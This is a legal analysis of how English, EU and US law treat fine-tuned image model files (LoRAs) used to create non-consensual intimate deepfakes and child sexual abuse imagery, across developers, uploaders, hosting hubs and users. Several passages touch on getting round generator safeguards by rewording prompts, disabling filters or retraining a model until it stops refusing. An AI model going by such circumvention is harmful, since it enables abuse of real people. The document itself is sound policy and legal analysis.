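Two other offences cover creating or requesting the images, rather than the tools. They come from Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Section 66E makes it a crime to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another adult who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they do. Section 66F makes it a crime to request such an image. The law firm Richard Nelson LLP explains in *Sharing images without consent* that a request can be public or private and is an offence even if nobody creates the image, though the accused can try to prove a reasonable excuse.

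These offences fit D's conduct well. If D generates a nude picture of V, on a home computer or on a hub's hosted generator, D has created an image without her consent and doesn't have to share it to be guilty. If D asks someone on a forum to make the picture, D has requested one. B neither creates nor requests an image by uploading a LoRA. Before section 66I, a prosecutor would have had to argue that B encouraged or assisted D's crime, which is difficult if B never knew that D existed.

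There is a smaller gap in D's liability. If D asks B for a *LoRA* of V, section 66F may not apply, because D has asked for a tool rather than an image. D might still be guilty of encouraging B to commit the tool offence, provided the request makes the sexual purpose clear.

Convicting someone of the creation or request offences also does not remove the model file. Part 5 of the Crime and Policing Act gives courts a power to order people convicted of these offences to delete images, but it was not yet in force at 25 August 2026. The definition of an image includes stored data "capable of conversion into" one. A prosecutor could try to apply this to a LoRA, but the phrase more naturally describes an encoded picture than a set of adjustments that needs a base model and a prompt to produce one. Courts also cannot make the order for an offence under section 66I.

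### Dual-use tools and safety research

The main objection to tool offences is that they may criminalise people who do nothing abusive. An adapter that improves how a model depicts human anatomy might serve painters, makers of lawful adult fiction and abusers. Neither section 46A nor section 66I requires the unlawful purpose to be the only or main one. The purpose requirement protects people who make general tools, but someone who makes an openly sexual tool for photorealistic images of adults may have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, for which they bear the burden of proof.

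The obvious way for safety researchers to find out whether a model can produce illegal images is to try to generate them, but they may commit a crime if they succeed. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson accepted that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to "significant legal risk", so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

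Researchers can partly avoid the difficulty with images of adults. Bouchaud and Semenzin used an AI-generated woman, and an intimate picture of someone who doesn't exist is not an image of another person under section 66E. That method does not work for child sexual abuse material, because an indecent pseudo-photograph is illegal even if the child is imaginary.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, allow the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The list includes section 46A, the creation and request offences, and the main offences on indecent images of children. The Secretary of State may also attach conditions and fees to an authorisation. Testers have no defence under these sections until the regulations are made and they are authorised. Independent researchers may find authorisation harder to get than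 large companies do.

Section 66I is missing from the list. The omission matters mainly for researchers who adapt or supply models, since possessing an intimate image generator is not a crime and the list already covers making test images. Fine-tuning a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed counts as adapting it, and sending the result to a colleague counts as supplying it. A researcher could argue that the model was for testing rather than "for use as a generator", or that keeping it on a secure machine was a reasonable step. Section 66J also provides a defence for acts done to prevent crime anywhere in the world, which is not limited to the police and could plausibly cover serious safety work. The Secretary of State can also add section 66I to the list by regulations.

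Others thought the testing provisions demanded too little of companies. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a peer complained that the measure was "permission, not obligation". Their amendment would have required companies to assess the risk that their models could generate child sexual abuse material, and to deal with any risk within 14 days. Section 111 as enacted contains only the permission, so A can lawfully release a general model without first applying to test it in this way.

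### EU criminal law

EU criminal law has focused on images rather than tools. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise producing or altering material, without a person's consent, to make that person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public. The conduct must be likely to cause the victim serious harm. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply.

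This minimum is narrower than English law. The directive does not require member states to criminalise making sexual images of V if D keeps them private. It also does not require a separate offence for B's LoRA, which is not itself an image of V. B might be liable for aiding and abetting if D publishes the images, but that would depend on national rules about how much B had to know. Member states can go further than the directive, so B's position may differ between countries.

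On child sexual abuse, the EU is moving closer to the British approach. In June 2026, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a revised child sexual abuse directive that addresses AI systems "designed or adapted" to produce such material. This wording resembles "made or adapted" in section 46A, and likewise suggests that purpose-built models would be covered but general ones would not. The term "AI system" may be harder to apply than the British "thing", because a LoRA is only a component until someone combines it with a base model and software to run it.

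A provisional agreement becomes law only after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, formally adopt the text. Readers should confirm its adoption in the EU's Official Journal before relying on it. Even after adoption, a directive cannot make anyone criminally liable by itself. Prosecutors could charge B with a new tool offence only once a member state had put it into national law, and only for what B did after that law took effect.

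## Does the EU ban on nudification tools cover a fine-tuned model file?

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools covers an app that undresses people in photographs, but it probably doesn't cover a LoRA file on its own. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a model is only a component of a system. A hosted generator is a system, so C, the hub that runs one in the earlier example, faces the clearest risk of the four parties.

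The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) created the ban by amending Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It followed a scandal early that year over sexual images people made with Grok (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Unlike the EU's directives on sexual abuse, the ban applies directly in every member state, and authorities enforce it mainly through fines.

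### Which images the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that material being generated.

Under Recital 12, "realistic" refers to the person, not the setting, so the ban covers a believable picture of V naked on the moon but not a cartoon of her. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law's articles, but they cannot override the articles.) A realistic picture of V in a bikini is also not covered if it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity. Under Article 5(1b), edits to an existing intimate picture count only if they expose more of the body or change the sexual activity.

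Consent must be both explicit and specific, which could be a problem for an adult performer who sells a LoRA of herself. Her general permission for customers to make whatever they like may not count as consent to each picture. Under Recital 12, anyone who distributes a tool intended for intimate images should also do so in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. A website can build in such a check far more easily than the seller of a downloadable file.

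Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. The material can be wholly synthetic, and consent is irrelevant. According to Recital 13, safety researchers may need to generate such material to check whether a system complies with the ban. However, the article's exception applies only where national law provides a defence, so a researcher in a country without one can't safely rely on the recital.

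### How a provider or deployer breaks the ban

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A provider can be liable under Article 5(1a) on two separate grounds.

One ground is the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines by the information the provider supplies with it, such as instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A service that advertises that it can undress women in photographs easily meets this test.

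The other ground is a lack of safeguards, and it requires no bad intention. An authority has to establish three things:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can obtain the material without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

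The EU ban is stricter than the English tool offences, which require more than a model's ability to make unlawful images. A company that sells a general image editor without mentioning nudity or installing a filter might break the EU ban but commit no offence under section 66I.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. According to recital 12, this includes misusing a lawful tool or getting round its safeguards. It does not include generating such material by accident, or using a badly protected tool for something lawful.

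Fines can reach €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the limit is the higher figure. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000. An individual who isn't running a business has no turnover, so the only stated limit is €35 million. A real fine would be far smaller, because the Act requires penalties to be proportionate.

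### Is a model file an AI system?

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. Model weights do nothing until a program loads them. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, and need further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A LoRA is even further from being a system because it needs a base model to function as a model.

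The wording of the 2026 amendments supports this reading. A new article on detecting bias refers to "AI systems and models", and a revised article on supply chains lists AI systems, AI models, tools and components separately. The nudification ban mentions only AI systems. Courts usually treat such differences within one text as deliberate.

Recital 12 offers some evidence for a broader reading. It mentions "open-source releases" when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, and its list of safeguards includes cleaning training data and training a model to refuse requests. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to affect some openly released AI and some training decisions. But neither passage shows that the ban covers weights alone, because an open-source release often also includes a program and an interface, and the provider of a complete system can be responsible for how the model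 inside it was trained.

Commentators have not settled whether the ban covers a fine-tuned model file. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) writes that it isn't obvious whether distributing weights falls under the ban. He then asserts that anyone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that uploading the file is unlawful, but he doesn't explain why the file counts as a system. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend that the new rules "should also cover" the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that the rules don't clearly do so already.

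The narrow reading is stronger, particularly because courts are reluctant to uphold large fines on an uncertain legal basis. On that reading, B's position depends on how B packages the LoRA:

| What B publishes | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|
| A LoRA file | Probably not: it is a component of a model |
| A full model with the LoRA merged in | Probably not: it is a model without an interface |
| The full model packaged with a program that runs it | Probably |
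| A web app that runs the model for visitors | Yes |

B can therefore stay outside the ban by leaving out the interface, even though free programs that supply one are easy to find. An authority might argue that B has supplied a system in parts if the LoRA's page links to a base model, recommends a program and gives the exact settings for undressing someone. That argument is plausible, but it would be much weaker if the page offered only the file, a title and a few sample pictures.

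### Is A responsible for what B's changes make possible?

Suppose A releases a complete system, including a program to run the model, so that the ban can apply to A. Köver writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, creates a new system and is liable for it. Article 5 contains no such rule. Article 25 of the AI Act does transfer responsibility from the original provider to someone who modifies a system, but it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the guidelines suggest someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become a provider by using more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than a LoRA uses.

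A's protection comes instead from the words "without requiring significant technical modification". How far they protect A depends on whether "significant" refers to the effort or the effect of the modification. If effort were the test, few LoRAs would count as significant, because training one is quick and loading a finished one takes a few clicks. A would then have to guard against almost anything that strangers might train. If effect is the test, a LoRA that gives the system a new ability is a significant modification.

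An interpretation based on effect fits the text better, because the article's test is what the system's *own* design, training and capabilities make foreseeable. It also fits the statement in recital 12 that the ban should not stop providers from developing technical capabilities. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, had asked for something similar, with the ban covering only systems without adequate safeguards. It also warned that overregulation could jeopardise open-source development.

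Even so, this ground protects A only if the modification makes the images possible. If A's system cannot produce realistic nudity and B's LoRA adds it, A has a good argument. The case is harder if A's system already produces realistic nudes and the LoRA adds only V's face. A can argue that the system could not depict V until B changed it, while an authority can argue that A supplied the sexual capability and that users predictably add faces. If A's system is an image editor that will undress V in an uploaded photograph on request, nobody needs to modify it. Most of the popular editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested would do this without modification.

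The same distinction applies when users bypass safeguards. Recital 12 requires providers to account for foreseeable ways of doing this without significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt is certainly one of these, and switching off a separate filter by changing a single setting probably is too. Retraining a model until it stops refusing is more likely to count as significant modification.

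B can't use this argument if B offers a complete system for undressing people. B would then be liable because of the system's intended purpose, and the words about technical modification belong to a different ground, the one based on missing safeguards.

### Can a hobbyist be a provider?

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not those that Article 5 prohibits. B therefore can't avoid the ban by attaching an open-source licence. That doesn't mean the ban applies to everyone who uploads a prohibited system.

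"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and the Act defines making available as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A free product can still be part of a commercial activity, as when a company gives away an app to attract customers. But the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on EU product rules, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists should not normally count. Many of the people who shared models of real people on Civitai uploaded only one. Even if that model had been a complete system, it would be hard to call the upload commercial. It would be much easier to call an account's activity commercial if it had hundreds of uploads and also took paid commissions.

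"Putting into service" does not have to be commercial, but it means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for one's own use. Private individuals who download a tool for themselves are generally not deployers. A hobbyist who gives a complete nudification program to other private individuals may therefore fall outside both definitions, which would leave a gap in the ban.

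It is also unclear whether the ban covers old uploads. If B first made a system available in 2024, B could argue that this placed it on the market before the ban existed. An authority could answer that EU product law generally applies to each unit of a product separately, so each new download is a new supply. Köver reports that companies had until 2 December 2026 to adapt their systems, which implies that the ban applies to services already on the market. That is easier to accept for a service that its provider still operates than for a file that its author uploaded two years ago and then forgot.

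### What changes when the hub runs the model?

When C runs a hosted generator under its own name, it offers a complete AI system commercially and is very likely the provider, even if other people trained the models. This should hold even if other companies do some of the computing, as with Civitai's generator, because C still offers the service as its own.

C is most at risk under the missing-safeguards ground. A visitor who picks a LoRA of V and a nudity adapter from a menu has not made a technical modification in any ordinary sense. C built the menu, and the article lists "user-facing functionalities" among the features that can make a result foreseeable. C's rules may ban models of real people, as Civitai's do, but such a ban helps C only to the extent that C enforces it.

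Recital 12 also sets higher expectations for providers that keep effective control of a system through a platform or web interface. Their safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law. C can do this, unlike A and B, and can also remove a reported LoRA from the generator within minutes.

The position is different if a user builds the tool, as with Spaces on Hugging Face. The user develops, names and publishes the app, so the user looks like the provider and the company looks more like a host. If the user is also a hobbyist, the ban may not clearly cover any provider. This matters because Bouchaud and Semenzin found safeguards in very few Spaces. An authority could argue that a company which supplies the computing power and promotes popular Spaces is itself offering the system, but that argument is hard to make under the definition of a provider while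 the app carries someone else's name.

C might also be a deployer when it runs a generator, but this adds little to its liability. The ban applies to a deployer only if it uses the system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material, and a hub that processes all kinds of requests normally lacks that purpose. C would have that purpose if its staff made nude pictures of V to advertise the service.

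When C only stores B's file, the ban probably does not apply to C. C did not develop the file, and Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not hosting it. Under Article 2(5), the AI Act also does not affect the liability rules for hosts in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces Article 2(5) in its marked-up copy of the AI Act.

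### Does the ban apply to private users?

The Commission announced that the prohibited systems cannot be "used in the EU". Alexandersson goes further, writing that a private individual who generates a nude picture of someone on a home computer directly breaks the law. That claim probably misstates the AI Act.

Article 5(1)(ba) mentions "use" without specifying by whom, but Article 5(1a) limits the prohibition to cases where a *deployer* uses the system for the prohibited purpose. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. D is therefore not a deployer if D makes sexual pictures of V at home for private reasons, but would be if D sold the pictures or made them for an employer.

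One way an authority might try to bring D within the ban is to argue that the activity stops being personal once D publishes the pictures. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to a comparable exception in data protection law in *Lindqvist* (2003), when it held that publishing information about people on an open website was not a purely personal activity. This argument would not work if D kept the pictures private.

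A court would probably reject the other argument, which is that D becomes a *provider* by combining A's model, B's LoRA and a program into a system for D's own use. "Putting into service" can include own use, and as a provider D would lose the private-use exception, which covers only deployers. But a provider must put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and someone running software at home hardly does that. The argument would also remove most of the exception for people who assemble their own tools.

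D's liability therefore depends mainly on national criminal law, as Alexandersson acknowledges when he discusses enforcement. He mentions the Swedish offences of invading privacy, defamation and child pornography. The ban does not prevent prosecutions under such laws (recital 15). But if D keeps the pictures of V to himself and V is an adult, neither the AI Act nor the minimum rules in the EU's directive on violence against women may apply to him, and whether he is liable will vary by country.

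### What are "reasonable and adequate" safeguards?

The articles do not define "reasonable and adequate", although a provider's liability may depend on what the phrase means. While the ban was still a proposal, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) criticised the drafts for lacking detail.

Recital 12 of the final regulation lists possible safeguards, including filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, restricting uses in the terms of service, and letting people report misuse. Measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

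A provider still has to guess how much reduction is sufficient, because the regulation sets no acceptable error rate. A hosted generator that blocks 99% of 100,000 requests to undress someone still produces 1,000 pictures. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood, and in a conflict the article prevails.

Open-weight developers face a further difficulty because many of the safeguards in the recital work only if the provider controls the system. A can remove sexual images from the training data and train the model to refuse requests, but when users report a way round these safeguards, A can fix only the next version. Under the recital, corrections need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, so A should not have to do the impossible. This could also make an open release easier to defend than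 a hosted service with the same model, even though misuse of the open release is harder to stop.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December 2026 and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Anyone applying the ban to a model file should check what the draft says about models, modification and repositories, and whether the final version changes it. Even the final guidelines would not settle the matter, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

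### Who enforces the ban?

National authorities enforce most of the ban, but the AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles certain systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into the largest online platforms. A hub that runs other companies' models would normally answer to a national authority, unless it were large enough to count as one of those platforms. The ban also applies to developers outside the EU who offer their services to people there, as Euronews (2026) reports, so being based in the United States does not exempt a hub.

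Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported before the ban took effect that only eight of the 27 member states had designated a national authority, and that even those had limited powers until national legislation was in place. Germany has since designated its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which according to Köver has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act.

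NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but these sites are the easiest cases because they are complete systems with an obvious purpose. An authority that pursued B would first have to identify an anonymous uploader and then show that a LoRA is an AI system.

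According to the European Commission, individuals such as V can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court to enforce the ban. Her strongest case would be against C, if its generator made the pictures. Recital 16 also preserves her rights under national law over her image, privacy and dignity. She can rely on those rights against B or D without proving that either is a provider or a deployer.

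## What can US law do about a person who uploads a harmful fine-tune?

US federal law can readily punish B for posting sexual images of V alongside a LoRA, but it has no offence that clearly covers uploading the LoRA itself. The relevant crimes concern who publishes or possesses an image and whom it depicts. To convict B for uploading the file alone, a prosecutor would have to connect it to an image that someone made or tried to make. This is easier if V is a child, because much more of what D might do with the file is then a federal crime. Some states have begun to regulate the tools directly.

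### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, so the offence does not cover an obvious cartoon.

If V is an adult, the prosecution has to prove four further things:

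- V did not consent to the publication. Her consent to the image's creation is not enough.
- V had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows "in a public or commercial setting".
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to harm V, or the publication did harm her, for instance psychologically or financially.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If V is a child, the maximum is three years, and the prosecution instead has to prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

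B does not publish an intimate image by uploading a LoRA, because the file is a set of corrections to another model. But uploaders often add sample images to show what a model can do. If B illustrates the LoRA with a realistic nude of V, that sample is a digital forgery, and B may be guilty if it harms V, even without intending to. B could avoid this by leaving out the samples, which the LoRA does not need to work.

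D commits no crime under the Act by making a nude picture of V and keeping it. English law differs because section 66E covers creation. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult is a separate crime under the Act, with a maximum sentence of 18 months in prison. A threat to release a LoRA of V probably doesn't count, since releasing it would not itself publish a forgery.

Many of the openly sexual models on hubs imitate adult performers, so the condition about commercial settings could matter for them. A defendant might argue that a performer has already exposed her body commercially. The performer could answer that she never exposed what the image shows, because the scene never happened. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critique on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that one interpretation of the Act would effectively deny protection to adult performers.

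Anyone convicted must forfeit property used to commit the crime or make it easier. D could therefore lose a computer and the models stored on it, but B's upload would stay online. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images on request, a duty that concerns C.

### Sexual images of children

Federal law still uses the term "child pornography". The definition in section 2256 of the US Code, *Definitions for chapter*, covers images made by using a real child in sexually explicit conduct, and computer-generated images indistinguishable from them. It also covers any image created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in such conduct.

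If V is a child, D's images fall under the provision on identifiable minors, even if B trained the LoRA on ordinary holiday photographs. V must be recognisable as an actual person, but the prosecution does not have to prove who she is. The definition also covers an adult if someone used a picture of her as a child to make the image, so it would protect an adult survivor like Olivia.

If an uploader uses an actor's childhood pictures to make sexually explicit previews for a model, those previews could be child pornography even if the actor is now an adult. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a model on the site that was explicitly for sexual content and showed an actress with a teenage appearance. A reverse image search of its previews returned pictures of her as a child.

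Under section 2256, an image is sexually explicit only if it shows a sexual act, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or a "lascivious exhibition" of certain body parts, so nudity alone is not enough. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers some nude pictures of children that do not meet this definition, if the publisher had the required intent. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* argues that by covering these pictures, Congress discarded the limits that had protected the older laws from constitutional challenge.

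The main offences are in section 2252A of the US Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*. Distributing or receiving the material carries 5 to 20 years in prison for a first offence. Possessing it carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child was under 12 or had not reached puberty. Making an altered image of an identifiable child in order to distribute it carries up to 15 years.

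Prosecutors can also use section 1466A of the US Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, which covers obscene images of any kind, including drawings, even if the child does not exist. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Under section 2252A, by contrast, a defendant can usually escape conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to produce the image, but this defence isn't available for images of an identifiable child such as V.

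### From the image to the model

In one prominent federal case involving an altered model, prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin over images he allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. The charges were producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and sending them to a child. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that he added software components to the program so that it could depict human genitalia. Prosecutors did not charge him separately for modifying the model, so the case provides no precedent for prosecuting someone like B, who only shares a file. Court dockets may contain newer cases against model makers.

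**Aiding and abetting.** A person who intentionally helps someone else commit a federal crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The helper must want the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers will misuse a product is usually not enough. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales, partly because failing to stop lawbreaking dealers is different from joining in their crimes. If B uploads a neutral likeness model, B can make a similar argument, but it would be much less persuasive if B named the file "V undressed" and listed prompts for making nude pictures of her.

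D's conduct must also be a crime for B to be guilty of aiding it. If V is an adult and D keeps the pictures private, D has not broken the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the laws on child sexual abuse, so B has not aided a crime under either. If V is a child, D commits a crime as soon as D knowingly possesses a sexually explicit image of her.

**Conspiracy.** Conspiracy requires an agreement, which B normally doesn't have with strangers who download a file. But if D pays B to make a LoRA of a child and they discuss the abusive images D plans to make, their messages may prove an agreement. A long business relationship can also be evidence. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor huge quantities of morphine for years and encouraged him to buy more.

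Sections 2252A and 1466A also punish attempts, which require intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Training a LoRA on a child's photographs could be such a step if messages or saved prompts show that the person planned to generate abusive images. An attempt charge is the closest federal equivalent to the English offence of making a generator, but prosecutors must prove that the person planned an image crime.

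**Advertising and soliciting.** Section 2252A makes it a crime to advertise, distribute or solicit material in a way meant to make others believe that it "is, or contains" an obscene image of a child or a sexually explicit image of a real one. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *United States v. Williams* (2008). It can apply even when the promised image doesn't exist, so D may be guilty just for asking for one on a forum. It fits a LoRA less well, because if B advertises that a file can *make* abusive images, B has not necessarily represented that it contains any. B would be at greater risk if B claimed on the page that abuse images were bundled with the file, or displayed some there as samples.

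**Possessing the training images.** If B trained the LoRA on child sexual abuse material, a prosecutor can charge B with possessing or receiving those images without resolving the legal status of the model. This is probably the simplest case to bring against a maker of the models that the Internet Watch Foundation found on dark web forums. But the prosecutor needs evidence that B knowingly had the images, and the charge doesn't work against someone who trained on ordinary photographs or only reposted another person's LoRA.

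**Treating the model as an image.** The US Code defines a "visual depiction" to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Section 2252A also covers material that *contains* child pornography. A prosecutor could argue that a LoRA is stored data that software converts into pictures, so anyone who distributes the file distributes the pictures.

This argument is strongest for a model that has memorised an abuse image and reproduces it on a simple prompt, the kind of model Gorwa and Veale compare to a compressed archive. A court would still need evidence that B knew the model could do this.

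For other models, the argument is too broad. A LoRA can contribute to countless images, depending on the base model, the prompt and the initial random noise, and most of them may be lawful. If the ability to produce an illegal image were enough, many general image models would be contraband and A would be a distributor of child pornography. Congress added the words about stored data in 1996, when it was concerned with images on computer disks. Courts also tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so they would probably reject this reading unless the file reproduced a particular image.

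### How the First Amendment limits these laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including most pictures. The Supreme Court has held that it doesn't protect obscenity or sexual images made by abusing real children. The Court excluded the two for different reasons, which makes synthetic images hard to classify.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing sexual images of real children, even at home, because such a ban protects the victims and reduces demand for further abuse. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a child, because the ban did not require that the images be obscene and nobody had abused a child to make them.

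Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which is mostly limited to obscene images. In findings reproduced in the US Code (2022), Congress recorded experts' view that generating realistic images by computer would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, but Anderegg allegedly generated his images on a laptop.

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge against him. The government had conceded that his images did not depict an actual child, so *Osborne* did not directly apply. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of the opinion, sets out the government's four arguments for banning possession of such images at home:

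- Offenders may use the images to groom children.
- The images may normalise abuse.
- A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse.
- Convincing synthetic images make it harder to prove that a real child appears in a picture.

The judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002 and that they had no power to overrule it. They expressed misgivings, and two of the three joined a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They also noted that *Free Speech Coalition* left room for stronger evidence linking synthetic images to abuse, which the government had not supplied. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Either court may since have agreed to reconsider the decision, so its current status is worth checking.

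The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a child remain. A person may therefore have a constitutional right to possess an obscene synthetic image at home but still face prosecution for generating it there. The appeals court did not decide whether the production charge is constitutional.

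*Anderegg* also gives D little help if V is a real child. The Supreme Court observed in *Free Speech Coalition* that altered images of identifiable children harm those children, but it did not rule on such images. The Fifth Circuit later held in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) that the First Amendment does not protect them. *Stanley* does not help B either, because a right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to supply it to others.

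### Are model weights speech?

If Congress banned harmful fine-tunes directly, B could argue that publishing weights is protected speech. The Sixth Circuit accepted a related argument in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but treated the order as a restriction on what the program did.

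Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because people can't read them to learn an idea. B might reply that people publish weights to share research or artistic methods. Courts have not settled the question, and the answer may depend on how the ban is written. A ban on files made to produce obscene images, or sexual images of identifiable children, would probably be constitutional. A ban on every model that can depict an imaginary child in a sexual scene would also restrict the creation of some images protected under *Free Speech Coalition*.

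Even if weights are speech, the First Amendment may not protect B from liability for deliberately helping someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. B is unlikely to concede this, so evidence of how B described and promoted the LoRA would again be crucial.

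### B and D under federal law

The table below shows the likely results for the main variants of the example. The column for a child covers images that are sexually explicit under section 2256.

| Conduct | V is an adult | V is a child |
|---|---|---|
| B uploads a LoRA trained on ordinary photographs, without sexual samples | Probably no crime, unless B intentionally helps someone publish a forgery | Probably no crime, unless B intended abusive images or intentionally helped someone make them |
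| B adds realistic sexual samples | Up to 2 years if the Act's other conditions are met | 5 to 20 years for distribution |
| D makes an image and keeps it | No crime under the statutes discussed here | Up to 10 years for possession, or 20 if V is under 12 or prepubescent |
| D publishes the image | Up to 2 years if the Act's other conditions are met | 5 to 20 years for distribution |

### State laws against nudification tools

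Minnesota has gone further than Congress by regulating the tool itself. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first state to ban nudification technology outright. Since 1 August 2026, anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, software or other service must not let users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The law also bans advertising such tools.

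The word "download" suggests that the ban isn't limited to web apps. A prosecutor could argue that the LoRA counts as software and that B controls it until B deletes the upload. B could reply that the LoRA is only data, and that it generates new pictures instead of nudifying existing ones. The second point may depend on the statute's full definition of "nudify".

B might also rely on an exception for tools that require skill from the user. The Minnesota House Research Department (2026) describes the exception as covering technical skill, including artistic skill. Someone using a LoRA at home has to install a program, find a compatible base model and write a prompt, but free software has made these steps fairly easy. The exception would be much harder to apply to a hosted generator that undresses people with one click.

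The penalties are civil, so B would not go to prison. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so ten downloads could expose B to up to $5 million. V could separately sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and a court order against B.

MultiState reports that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools. California's AB 621 (2025) also allows claims against people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid, the disclosure of sexual deepfakes. That law could cover a person like B without proof that B wanted V's images published, but only if someone disclosed an image. Whether a state's law applies to a LoRA depends on its exact wording, which readers should check.

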